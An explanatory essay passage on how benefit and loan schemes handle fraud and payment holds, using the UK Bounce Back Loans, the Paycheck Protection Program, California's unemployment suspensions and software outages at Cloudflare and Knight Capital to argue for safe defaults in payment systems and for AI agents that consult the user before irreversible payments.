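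The limit per card works because the bank checked who its customers were when it opened their accounts. A thief with 100 stolen cards that nobody has reported can take at most £15,000 a day. A benefit or loan scheme that accepts new applicants during an emergency has made no such check, so a cap on each applicant does little to limit a thief who can invent 10,000 of them.

### The Bounce Back Loan Scheme

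Britain's government faced this problem in spring 2020, when it offered capped loans to small businesses that the pandemic had shut. An earlier loan scheme required banks to judge whether each business was viable, and small firms were stuck in its backlog. A survey of accountants in mid-April suggested that a third of businesses probably could not get enough cash to last more than two weeks of lockdown.

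Britain's finance minister proposed the Bounce Back Loan Scheme on 21 April, and it opened on 4 May. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020), a business could borrow a quarter of its annual turnover, up to £50,000. It certified its own turnover and confirmed that the pandemic had affected it and that it could repay. Banks still had to check identities and screen for fraud and money laundering, but did not have to verify what the business said about itself. The government did not let them assess whether borrowers could afford the loans, so it guaranteed the full amount.

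Officials warned ministers about the risk before the launch. The business department's accounting officer, the civil servant answerable for its spending, would not proceed without a written order from the minister. Nor would the British Business Bank, the state-owned body that ran the scheme. Ministers gave the orders. A review by the accountants PwC found that a "very high" risk of fraud would remain whatever precautions the banks took. Ross and Kehoe (2026), in *Boris Johnson’s government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable*, quote the British Business Bank's warning of abuse "by individuals and by participants in organised crime".

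Banks approved 268,000 loans worth £8.4 billion in the first week, and by the end of the first month they had approved 699,000 worth £21.3 billion. Officials had expected total lending of between £18 billion and £26 billion, but it reached about £46.5 billion across roughly 1.5 million loans. The £50,000 cap limited the size of each loan but not the number of borrowers, which officials had badly underestimated.

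The cap also failed to limit the total one person could take. Steven Brookes, a Cornish businessman, could not legally run a company because of an earlier conviction for stealing phones. Ross and Kehoe report that he applied in his wife's name without her consent, inflated turnover figures, and obtained six loans of £50,000 through five companies. He spent the money on school fees, an Audi and a holiday at Disneyland. In 2026 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

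At first, lenders had no shared way to spot a business that had already borrowed elsewhere. The British Business Bank had warned that there was no time to arrange one before the launch, and it introduced a check on 2 June. By one estimate, up to 2.3% of the loans approved before then were duplicates, worth about £490 million if they were of average size. *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025), the final report of the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, Tom Hayhoe, dates the sharing of loan data among banks even later, after two thirds of the money had been lent.

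### Checks that would have taken minutes

The Chancellor had pointed to Swiss and German schemes as models. Both guaranteed the full loan and skipped the usual credit assessment, but made banks check details such as turnover. Swiss banks did this with automated systems, and a central check caught applicants who applied more than once. The Swiss scheme opened on 25 March, almost six weeks before Britain's, so these checks did not have to delay the launch. The National Audit Office did not compare fraud rates across the three countries, so it is unclear how much the checks saved.

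British banks could have done something similar for many borrowers. They approved loans to existing business customers within one to three days and already held records of money coming into those customers' accounts. Yet Ankura's *Fraud and Corruption in COVID Bounce Back Loans* quotes a parliamentary committee's finding that the scheme did not require lenders to compare claimed turnover with those records. A program could have made the comparison in seconds and sent only large mismatches to a person. New customers had no such records, and some already waited four to twelve weeks.

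Staged payments would have reduced the risk further. Each business could have received up to £10,000 at once and the rest after its bank had checked its turnover and looked for duplicates. That would have put at most £7 billion of the first month's loans at risk before the checks, a third of the £21.3 billion that banks approved. The average loan was about £30,500, and a business could borrow no more than three months' sales, so £10,000 was at most about a month's sales for an average borrower. It could still have covered many firms' most urgent bills during the checks. A firm with a large rent bill due that week would have needed a quick way to ask for more.

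### What the loans cost and what they saved

Estimates of fraud in the scheme have varied widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Forecast of all losses, from fraud and business failure | £15–26 billion |
| 2021 | The business department's estimate of fraud | £4.9 billion |
| July 2022 | Loans that lenders suspected of fraud | £1.1 billion |
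| June 2025 | Loans that lenders suspected of fraud | £1.88 billion |
| December 2025 | Loans that lenders suspected of fraud | Almost £1.9 billion |

The last figure comes from the UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), which adds that the state has paid lenders £1.6 billion on these loans. Each lender decides for itself when to mark a loan as suspicious, and a lender that gets its money back from the state either way has little reason to look hard, so the figure doesn't show that fraud was less than half what the department feared in 2021. On the other hand, some of these borrowers may have done nothing wrong.

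Fraud that lenders have spotted accounts for only a small part of the cost. According to *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025), the state had paid lenders £11.15 billion under the guarantee by the end of June 2025, or 24% of the money lent, and £1.57 billion of that was for loans marked as suspicious. Most of the rest presumably covered loans to businesses that failed, and an unknown amount covered fraud that nobody had noticed. Ross and Kehoe put the cost at £11.9 billion by December 2026. That is well below the range forecast in 2020, but it will rise, because borrowers were still repaying about half of the loans in mid-2025.

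The earlier scheme with the backlog has done much better. Its lenders assessed each business and stood to lose 20% of any unpaid balance. They have suspected fraud in 0.2% of the money lent, compared with 4% for Bounce Back Loans, and the state has paid out on 9.5% of the scheme's loans, compared with 26%. The checks account for only part of the gap, because the earlier scheme made larger loans to businesses that were mostly bigger and could show they were viable. Many Bounce Back borrowers could not have got a loan from the earlier scheme in time, or at all.

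The benefits are harder to count. In its *Module 9 Opening Submissions* (2025) to the public inquiry into the pandemic, the British Business Bank argued that the state guarantees let lenders provide billions of pounds to keep businesses going and save jobs. But the bank ran the schemes, and its account doesn't establish how many businesses would have closed without a loan. Repayment figures don't establish that either. By June 2025 borrowers had repaid 16% of Bounce Back Loans in full and were on schedule with another 52%, which suggests that most applicants were genuine, but a firm that repays easily may never have needed the money.

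Whether the loss was worthwhile depends on how many of the loans kept open a business that would otherwise have closed. The £11.9 billion loss comes to about £7,900 per loan. If one loan in three saved a business, the state lost about £24,000 for each business saved. If one in 20 did, it lost nearly £160,000 for each, which is hard to justify for a firm with a handful of staff. The scheme's designers wrote no business case and set no objective beyond fast support for small firms, so they had no standard for judging either result.

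Even if paying quickly was right, many of the losses were avoidable. A duplicate check at launch would have delayed hardly any honest borrowers.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

The United States made a similar choice in April 2020 with the Paycheck Protection Program, which also relied largely on applicants' own statements that they qualified. The program lent about $800 billion through banks and forgave the loans of businesses that spent the money mainly on wages.

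In June 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the agency that ran the programme, estimated that $64 billion of these loans were potentially fraudulent, along with $136 billion from a separate disaster loan programme. The agency's managers put likely fraud across their pandemic programmes at $36 billion. They objected that the inspector general had counted warning signs as fraud, when a closer review often cleared the borrower. The inspector general replied that the warning signs came from real investigations and that the agency's reviews had missed cases.

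Both objections are reasonable. Two honest businesses in the same office can share an internet address, which looks suspicious, while a careful fraudster may leave no warning signs. Counting warning signs can therefore overstate fraud among flagged loans and miss it among the rest. A full audit of a random sample of loans would give a better estimate than either method.

### From fast payment to mass suspension in California

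California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department, went from paying too readily to stopping payments too broadly within a year. When the pandemic closed workplaces in March 2020, the department could not keep up with claims. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department could not automatically process nearly half of the 9.9 million claims filed online between March and September. To process claims faster, it automated more of the work and postponed some eligibility decisions.

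In a reply to the auditor, published in *Employment Development Department*, the agency said it had paid more than $112 billion on 18.8 million claims since March, compared with $22.9 billion on 3.8 million claims in 2010, the worst full year of the previous recession. It also said that a new federal programme lacked the safeguards of its ordinary scheme, and that criminal gangs had attacked the programme with stolen identities. In January 2021 investigators were looking into more than $4 billion in suspected fraud. The agency later raised its estimate of the fraud to about $20 billion.

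At the end of December 2020 the agency ran extra fraud checks on claims it was already paying. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* reports that the checks marked about 3.5 million as potentially fraudulent. The agency had already disqualified nearly two million of them, and it suspended payments on the other 1.4 million until the claimants could prove who they were. According to ABC7 News, the agency hurried to avoid paying criminals the extra $300 a week that Congress had just added to unemployment benefits. Many claimants first learned of the problem on New Year's Eve, when they could no longer get into their accounts.

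The agency told about 1.1 million people to verify their identities online. By 18 February, seven weeks later, the results were as follows, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*:

| Response | People |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |

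An unopened email might have gone to a thief who had abandoned the claim or to a laid-off cook whose spam filter caught it, and the agency could not tell which by waiting. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst later reported that about 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate. Someone who went four weeks without payment missed $1,200 from the new supplement, plus the ordinary benefit.

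The agency still had good reason to act on the remaining claims, since nearly half of them may have been fraudulent and paying them all without a check would have been expensive. With the costs assumed earlier for the tenant's £400, a 45% chance of error would justify a hold of a day or two but not one of three weeks or more. The agency therefore needed to check people quickly, which it could not do if it started with a million of them on the same day. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* describes how the rush to verify caused further delays.

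The new $300 supplement was the reason for the hurry, so the agency could have staged its payments, holding the supplement and continuing the ordinary benefit while it checked identities in weekly batches, starting with the most suspicious claims. Honest workers would have kept a basic income. The agency would have paid some criminals for a few more weeks, but it could still have stopped payment at once where it had strong evidence of theft, such as many claims paid into one bank account.

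### Cheap checks that prevent both errors

Checks before the first payment could have reduced the need for the mass suspension. California did not check all new claims against prison records, and it paid about $810 million on claims in the names of some 45,000 people in custody. This check runs overnight and affects an honest claimant only if the match is wrong. Looking for repeated addresses and bank accounts is just as quick, but a person should review the matches because honest claimants may share housing or a joint account.

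The agency could also have used its records to clear claimants. If an employer had reported a claimant's wages the year before and her bank details had not changed since an earlier honest claim, a thief was less likely to be collecting her benefits. Fraud software usually looks only for reasons to stop a payment, but looking for reasons to continue it saves reviewers' time and spares honest claimants a delay, as HMRC's check of wage records did in its Child Benefit pilot.

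Agencies have to measure whether such tools work, since a check that is easy to run can still burden claimants. The California State Auditor found that the department did not assess whether its many fraud tools were successful, and warned that poor ones could needlessly delay legitimate claimants. A designer can test a new check on old cases whose outcomes are known by counting how many wrong payments it would have caught and how many honest people it would have stopped.

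### How much money comes back

People who argue for paying first often assume that the agency can recover money it pays out by mistake. Britain's experience after the pandemic suggests that it will recover only a small part of that money. The government estimates that it lost £10.9 billion to fraud and error across its Covid schemes and has recovered £1.8 billion, or 17%. The true share is probably lower, because officials think the actual losses were higher.

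HMRC accounts for £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion. It already had teams that chase unpaid tax, and most businesses have to keep dealing with it. Bounce Back Loans were much harder to recover. Banks could claim on the guarantee before they had finished pursuing the borrower. The National Audit Office's December 2021 update, *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme*, found that investigators of serious loan fraud could take on only about 50 cases a year and had recovered £3 million. Based on the average loan size, lenders now suspect fraud in about 60,000 loans, which would take 1,200 years to investigate at that rate.

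The government has since blocked borrowers from dissolving their companies to escape the debt, and about 70,000 businesses have repaid or withdrawn their applications to dissolve, according to Hayhoe's report. Keeping a company open preserves the government's claim on it, but a company with no money still repays nothing. By spring 2026 the authorities had also banned 2,940 directors from running companies and secured criminal outcomes against 86 people. These penalties may deter future fraud, but they don't recover the money already lent.

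Asking people to repay voluntarily brought in very little. For three months in late 2025, people could return Covid money they were not entitled to, in some cases with no questions asked. UK Parliament's *Fraud* (2026), a minister's written answer, reports that eight recipients of business grants repaid a total of £108,785. This figure excludes any loans repaid because of the appeal, since borrowers were told to pay their lenders directly.

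Parliament has doubled the time limit for civil claims over Covid fraud to 12 years, and a new enforcement unit began investigations in June 2026. But Hayhoe judged that much of the missing money could not be recovered, because evidence had deteriorated and fraudsters had spent it or moved it abroad.

An agency that recovers little of what it wrongly pays should hold payments at a lower chance of error. If the tenant's agency expected to recover three quarters of its wrong payments, and a hold meant a £20 review and £50 of harm from a short delay, it would hold her £400 only if the chance of error exceeded 47%. If it actually recovers 17%, it should hold the payment when the chance exceeds 18%. An agency that guesses its recovery rate too high can therefore let through many payments it should have checked.

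Even a measured average recovery rate can mislead, because it mixes honest mistakes with theft. A tenant who was overpaid by accident still has the same address and bank account, so the agency can find her and deduct the money from future payments, whereas a thief who used a stolen identity has disappeared. The agency will therefore recover money most easily from people who made honest mistakes, whom it least wants to punish, and aggressive collection can harm them more than the overpayment harmed the agency. For payments at risk from organised fraud, it is safer to assume that none of the money will be recovered.

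Staged payments make recovery more likely and easier on the tenant. If the agency discovers in the second month that it has overpaid her by £100, it can deduct £10 from each of the next ten payments. If it had paid her whole entitlement at once, it would have to bill her. Each deduction also needs a limit, since taking the full £100 from one payment could leave her unable to cover her rent.

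## Building the default into the software

An agency can promise to keep paying a tenant while her eligibility is in doubt, and still run software that ends her benefit whenever a database is slow. Programmers tend to write the code for the normal case first, then handle errors in a line or two that the policy team rarely reads. The hypothetical program below runs once a month and checks whether the tenant's income is still under £1,200.

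```
eligible = false

try:
    record = look_up(tenant)
    if record.income < 1200:
        eligible = true
on any error:
    write_to_log(error)

if eligible:  pay(tenant)
else:         end_benefit(tenant)
```

The first line sets `eligible` to false, so the program denies by default. If the database doesn't respond, the program logs the error and continues with `eligible` still false, which ends the tenant's benefit and takes away her income. If the programmer had written `true` on the first line, the same outage would have let every payment in the run go out unchecked.

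The result of a blank income field is less predictable, because programming languages treat blanks differently. In JavaScript, a field that contains the empty value `null` counts as zero in this comparison, so the tenant passes. If the field is absent, the comparison is false and she loses her benefit.

The corrected version has a third answer:

```
function check(tenant):
    try:
        record = look_up(tenant, timeout = 5 seconds)
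    on timeout:          return UNKNOWN, "no answer from database"
    on any other error:  return UNKNOWN, "software fault"

    if record.income is blank:  return UNKNOWN, "income missing"
    if record.income < 1200:    return ELIGIBLE, "income under limit"
    return INELIGIBLE, "income over limit"

answer, reason = check(tenant)

if answer is ELIGIBLE:
    pay(tenant, current_amount)
else:
    pay(tenant, last_agreed_amount)
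    hold_review(tenant, reason, owner, deadline)
```

The final `else` handles every answer the programmer didn't plan for, so an auditor looking for a program's default should start there. In the first version, it ended the benefit. Now it continues the tenant's payments and refers her case to a reviewer, even when the check finds her ineligible, because a person should confirm that finding before she loses her income.

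OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks in web software, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its 2025 list. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), it covers applications that fail to prevent, notice or properly handle unusual situations.

### Making "held" a real state

A program with no status for held cases often leaves the decision field empty, and other programs may then misinterpret the blank. New Zealand's wrongful suspensions probably happened this way, when software treated unread forms as missing.

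A state model removes the guesswork by giving each case exactly one state at a time and listing the changes the software may make. For the tenant's monthly review, it could look like this:

| State | Meaning | Her payments | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The review is due but has not started | Continue | Checking |
| Checking | The software is comparing records | Continue | Approved, held |
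| Held | A named team has to act by a deadline | Continue at the last agreed amount | Checking, approved, refused, expired |
| Approved | She still qualifies | Continue at the current amount | None |
| Refused | A reviewer found that she no longer qualifies | Stop after a notice period | None |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a decision | Continue until the next review | None |

The software can't change a review's status from "checking" to "refused", so it can't end a recipient's benefit without a reviewer. It also can't change "expired" to "refused", so a missed deadline can't end the benefit either. The designer should put these rules in the database itself, which can then reject a forbidden change from any program, including a clean-up script written five years later.

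Evidence that arrives after a review closes starts a new review instead of reopening the old one. If two reviews in a row expire, the software should alert a manager. Otherwise, the agency could keep paying for years without a completed review.

A held case also needs a record of who has to do what, and by when:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | No answer from database |
| Owner | Payment systems team |
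| Held since | Monday, 09.12 |
| Deadline | Wednesday, 17.00 |
| Result at the deadline | Keep paying the last agreed amount |

The database should not save a held case if any of these fields is blank. The owner should be a team with a rota, because a case assigned to one caseworker will wait while she is on holiday.

Two changes to the same case can also arrive at almost the same time, such as a reviewer's refusal and the timer's expiry at 17.00. Each instruction should therefore specify the state the case must be in for the change to apply, as in "change this case from held to refused". The database carries out the first instruction and rejects the second, because the case is no longer held.

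The main drawback of a state model is its rigidity. Staff will meet cases that fit none of the six states, such as a tenant who dies during her review. The agency needs a quick way to add new states, because otherwise staff will choose the nearest existing one and the records will be wrong.

### Preparing an action before committing to it

In the corrected program, paying the tenant and holding her review are separate steps, so a crash between them would send the money and lose the review. Software can reduce this risk by first doing everything that might fail and recording the planned actions, and only then taking the step that has a real effect.

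Card payments often work this way. A hotel can authorise a payment before a guest arrives, which reserves the money on her card, and collect it when she checks out. According to *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, a business usually has seven days to collect an online payment and two days for most cards used in person. If it does nothing, the reservation lapses and the customer keeps her money.

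Stripe is also testing a setting that reverses this default. It captures the money about six hours before the hold on it would expire, unless the business has already cancelled the hold. A hotel that forgets to act would no longer lose the payment, but a guest who cancelled her stay could be charged if the hotel forgets to cancel the hold.

A benefit agency could prepare Friday's payments on Monday by running the checks, setting the amounts and confirming the bank details. If a check failed, staff would have four days to fix the problem before the recipient missed a payment. Facts can change by Friday, so just before it pays, the software should repeat the most important checks, such as whether anyone has reported the recipient's account stolen.

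Delaying a decision's effect can also protect people from adverse actions. When a reviewer decides to end the tenant's benefit, the software could schedule the change for 14 days later, notify the tenant, and let a caseworker cancel it if new evidence arrives. This cancellation window lets caseworkers correct mistakes found within the two weeks, such as a decision based on somebody else's payslip. But people who no longer qualify also receive payments for two more weeks, and the window does little for a tenant whose notice goes to an old address.

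When the 14 days are up, the program must check the current state of the case, because someone may have cancelled the decision. If the scheduling software has been down for a week, the program should also ask a manager before carrying out all the overdue terminations at once.

Committing creates another problem when no reply arrives. Suppose the agency tells its bank to pay the tenant £400 and hears nothing back. The agency needs to resend the instruction if it never reached the bank, but resending it could pay the tenant twice if the bank has already paid her.

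An idempotency key makes it safe to try again. It is a unique code that the agency attaches to the instruction and repeats whenever it resends it. In a draft internet standard, Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out how the receiving system should respond:

- If the key is new, it carries out the instruction.
- If it has already finished an instruction with that key, it returns the original result without repeating the action.
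- If it is still working on the first attempt, it reports a conflict.
- If the key is the same but the details differ, say £450 instead of £400, it rejects the instruction.

The agency has to create the key while preparing the payment and save it with the case, because making a new key for every attempt gives no protection against paying twice. The agency also needs to know how long the bank keeps each key. If the bank deletes it after 24 hours and the agency retries a Friday payment on Monday, the tenant could receive £800.

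### When a component stops responding

A five-second timeout prevents one payment from waiting forever, but the delays add up. If the program checks 5,000 payments one after another against a database that is down, it will spend almost seven hours waiting, and the tenant's payment run closes in one hour.

A circuit breaker shortens the wait. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a small program sits between the caller and the service it depends on, and counts recent failures. Once they pass a threshold, the program stops forwarding requests and immediately reports a failure for each one. After a set time, it tries the service again and resumes forwarding requests if the service has recovered. If the breaker trips after ten failures, the payment run spends 50 seconds waiting, and the remaining payments immediately get the answer `UNKNOWN`.

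Engineers call a tripped breaker "open", as in an electrical circuit, so an open breaker blocks requests to the database. That doesn't mean the system fails open, because whether the tenant gets paid depends on what the program does with `UNKNOWN`.

A breaker also blocks some checks that would have succeeded. If the database is slow but still working, ten failed requests could open the breaker and leave thousands of tenants on last month's amount. *Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends letting administrators open or close the breaker by hand and logging the calls that fail while it is open. A benefit agency can use that log to find the tenants it needs to check again.

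A circuit breaker can't help if the program that runs the checks freezes, because a frozen program raises no errors. Held cases will also pass their deadlines with nothing to expire them. A watchdog timer covers this fault. The program sends the watchdog a signal every minute, say, and if the signals stop, the watchdog restarts the program or alerts staff. The watchdog should run on separate equipment so that one power cut doesn't stop both.

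A watchdog may also restart a program that was only busy, and repeated restarts can do harm, as when the heating controllers in Lappeenranta kept restarting. After two or three failed attempts, the watchdog should alert a person. The program should send its signal only after completing real work, such as a pass through the overdue cases, because frozen software can go on sending signals.

### Failing open or closed with one setting

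Choices about how to handle errors are often scattered through thousands of lines of code. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, puts one of them in a single setting. Before Kubernetes accepts a change, such as starting a new program, it can send the change to a separate service, called an admission webhook, that checks it against the organisation's rules. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that the `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the webhook returns an error or doesn't respond within the time limit, which is ten seconds by default.

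```
failurePolicy: Fail      # reject the change (the default)
failurePolicy: Ignore    # let the change through
```

With `Fail`, a webhook outage blocks changes that follow the rules as well as those that break them. Programs already running carry on, so staff may not notice at first. But when a computer breaks down, Kubernetes has to start replacement programs elsewhere, which the webhook may have to approve. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes two webhooks that check each other's programs, so neither can restart if both go down together. The hosting company SysEleven has also seen failing webhook requests clog the central server until unrelated requests timed out, including attempts to fix the problem.

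With `Ignore`, work continues during the outage, but changes that break the rules can get in and stay there after the webhook recovers. As a compromise, the Kubernetes guide recommends letting webhooks that modify requests fail open and having a separate check examine the final result.

An auditor should read the setting in the running system, since the general default may not apply. For example, KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running, registered its own webhooks as `Ignore` in version 2.13, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation.

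A benefit system could have a similar list, with one line per action:

```
pay_instalment:  on_check_failure = pay_last_agreed_amount
end_benefit:     on_check_failure = block
```

Policy staff can compare these lines with the written policy without reading the rest of the code. Kubernetes offers only two choices, accepting or rejecting an action, but the benefit system also needs an option to pay a different amount.

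The setting applies only when a webhook fails to return a valid response. If a faulty webhook promptly returns a refusal, Kubernetes treats it as genuine. Kubernetes counts rejections caused by failed webhooks separately from genuine refusals, so operators can tell an outage from a rise in genuine refusals. A system that fails open needs another counter for the actions it let through unchecked, because during an outage it has no rejections to count.

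### Cloudflare's faulty file

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file of characteristics that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to this file, which normally has about 60, and pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the code detected the problem but had no instructions for handling it, so the program crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

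For customers on an older version, the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, the same mistake as reading a blank income field as zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore also turned away many real people.

For a while, Cloudflare's database produced a good or a bad file every five minutes, depending on which of its machines ran the query. The network alternately recovered and failed, and staff at first suspected an attack. They stopped the new files and restored an earlier one. Traffic was mostly flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

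A last-known-good configuration is an earlier version that worked. Cloudflare's software now keeps using the old file automatically when it can't read a new one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no old file is available, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and bot detection now fails open.

The same choice would be wrong for Cloudflare Access, which checks who people are before they reach a company's internal systems. During the outage, it blocked anyone it could not verify and showed them an error page. People who had already logged in could continue working. Blocking everyone else was inconvenient, but letting strangers in would have been worse.

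Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where a better default would have kept traffic moving. The bot-detection module could have fallen back on tested settings when it could not read the file, and the main software could have let traffic through when the module failed. A benefit agency should likewise put a default in both the program that checks income and the program that calls it, in case the income check fails in a way its programmer didn't foresee.

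Bot detection that runs on yesterday's configuration file may miss new attacks, and a benefit system that falls back on last year's rates may underpay every recipient. Each file therefore needs a maximum age, and the designer has to choose what the system does once a file passes it.

Cloudflare also used to send changes to its settings across its whole network within seconds. It now releases most of them gradually, in some services starting with customers on free plans, and reverses them automatically if errors rise. A benefit agency has no group of tenants whose payments matter less, so it could start with test accounts, then move to a small random group whose payments staff can correct the same day.

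### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Cloudflare's software stopped traffic that should have continued, whereas the software of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, kept trading on 1 August 2012 after it should have stopped. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the details. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

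Knight had installed new code on its order router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that activated it. The old code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code, so the server kept trading after each order was complete.

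In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

Several warnings and limits were in place, but none could stop the router:

- Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
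- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged on busy days.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so engineers tried to fix it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. Reverting to an earlier version had worked for Cloudflare, but Knight's earlier version contained the fault. A version is "known good" only if somebody has tested it with the inputs the system receives today.

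The SEC pointed out that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those going in. A benefit agency can make a similar comparison and have its software halt automatically if the totals don't match, for example if reviewers refused 30 tenants but the software is about to end 3,000 benefits.

A rate limit on adverse actions can help even when the agency doesn't know the correct total. If the agency normally ends 40 benefits a day, the software could stop at 80 and hold the rest until a manager has examined a sample. AWS planned a similar limit after an outage in October 2025. According to AWS, failures in its automatic equipment tests led to connection errors for more than eight hours. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS's plan for a "velocity control mechanism", which limits how much capacity one of its traffic-distribution systems can remove when those tests fail.

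A fault that wrongly ends ten benefits a day would never reach the limit of 80. The limit can also delay correct terminations, for example when a temporary programme closes and thousands of awards end on the same day. If that happens often, managers may start approving everything over the limit without checking it. California's suspension of 1.4 million claims would have exceeded any sensible limit, but the officials who ordered the suspension would presumably have lifted the limit.

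If these controls fail, staff need a halt switch. For Knight, the safe state was sending no more orders. Switching off an entire benefit system would stop everyone's payments, so its halt switch has to control each action separately.

| Action | Effect of the halt switch |
|---|---|
| New suspensions, terminations and debts | Stop |
| Payments to existing recipients | Continue at the last agreed amount |
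| New claims | The software accepts forms, and staff decide urgent cases by hand |
| Changes to bank details | Held until staff contact the recipient |

The staff on duty need permission to use the switch without waiting for a director, and the switch has to work when the main system is down. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a product that had failed. Security systems also locked some Cloudflare staff out of tools they needed. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people rehearsed using it in April 2026.

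During a halt, some of the payments that continue will be wrong, and undecided cases will pile up. The halt therefore needs an owner, a reason and a deadline, as a held case does.

### Testing by causing the fault

Ordinary tests mostly give a program valid data and check that it produces the right answer, so the code for handling errors may run for the first time in a real emergency. In fault-injection testing, engineers deliberately break something and see which state the system enters.

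Releasing software gradually is no substitute for testing it with faulty input. According to Google's report on its June 2025 outage, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released new code for one of its systems region by region. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change happened during the release. On 12 June, a change of that kind with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The program could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly around the world. A test that supplied a blank field would probably have exposed the fault before release.

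For the tenant's monthly review, a test of a database outage could look like this:

```
test "database outage":
    disconnect(database)
    run_monthly_review(test_tenant)

    expect review_state  = HELD
    expect hold_reason   = "no answer from database"
    expect payments_sent = exactly one, of £400
    expect benefit       = still active
```

The first program in this part of the tenant example would fail every check in the test. The test checks the payment as well as the review's recorded state, because a program could mark a review as held and still stop the tenant's payment. It also requires exactly one payment, because a check for "at least one" would miss a duplicate.

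Other faults need their own tests:

| Fault | Failure to look for | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The income field is blank | The software reads it as zero | A caseworker gets the held review, and payment continues |
| The bank pays but its reply is lost | The tenant gets £800 | The retry returns the first result, and she gets £400 |
| The file of benefit rates is unreadable | The payment program crashes | The program uses the previous file and alerts staff |
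| The program freezes before a hold's deadline | The review stays held indefinitely | The watchdog raises an alarm, and the review expires after the restart |
| The software tries to end 3,000 benefits in an hour | All 3,000 end | The first 80 enter the cancellation window, and the rest are held |
| Staff use the halt switch | Existing payments stop | Terminations stop, and payments continue |

Engineers should also test how the system behaves when its database works only some of the time. Cloudflare's fault was harder to diagnose than a steady failure would have been because good and bad files alternated.

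A test result applies only to the version tested, so these tests should run automatically whenever the code changes. Automatic code reviews can also help. In November, an instruction called `.unwrap()` crashed Cloudflare's software. The company now bans it from almost all code except tests and uses AI tools to flag any new use. Such a rule catches a known mistake, but it can't show which state the whole system enters when a component fails.

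Engineers can run most fault tests on a copy of the system with invented tenants. The copy may differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed, so they have to run some tests on the live system, where a mistake could delay real payments. The safest time for live tests is just after a payment run, when engineers have the most time to repair any damage before the next one.

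## Setting defaults for AI agents that act on accounts

An ordinary benefit program can take only the steps its programmers wrote. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a banking app, and it chooses its own steps. If the tenant tells an agent to pay her rent, it may search her email for the amount, move money out of her savings and send it to the landlord. The designer has to decide which of these steps should wait for the tenant's approval.

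### Asking before the step that can't be undone

Suppose the landlord's latest email gives new bank details. He may have changed banks, or a criminal may have broken into his email. The agent plans three steps:

1. Find the bank details and the amount due.
2. Send £400.
3. Check the landlord's website to see whether the rent has arrived.

The table shows the outcomes when the details turn out to be false, on the assumption that the tenant will ring the landlord and learn the truth if the agent asks her. The interruption takes about £5 worth of her time.

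| When the agent asks | Estimated chance that the details are false | Money that asking could still save | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 2% | £400 | £8 |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | 20% | £400 | £80 |
| Just after step 2 | 20% | £100 | £20 |
| After step 3 | 90% | £20 | £18 |

The estimate rises after step 1 because the new details differ from last month's, and again after step 3 because the website still shows the rent as unpaid. By then the agent has strong evidence of fraud, but the thief has moved most of the money. A system that asked only when the chance of error passed 50% would ask too late. The best time to ask is just before the payment, after the agent has finished its harmless research.

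*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on when to trust these agents, describes the choice of when to hand over a decision as an optimal-stopping problem. Waiting may produce evidence about whether the agent needs help, but an irreversible step taken in the meantime removes options. Handing over the decision is therefore most useful before the agent takes such a step, and a good warning has to come while recovery is still possible.

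The survey also discusses intervention advantage, which measures how much better the outcome would be if somebody stepped in now than if the agent carried on. It can differ between two tasks that are equally likely to fail, because asking a question may prevent only one of the failures. Chow's rule, which depends only on the chance of error, is the special case where the only alternative to acting is a hold with a fixed value.

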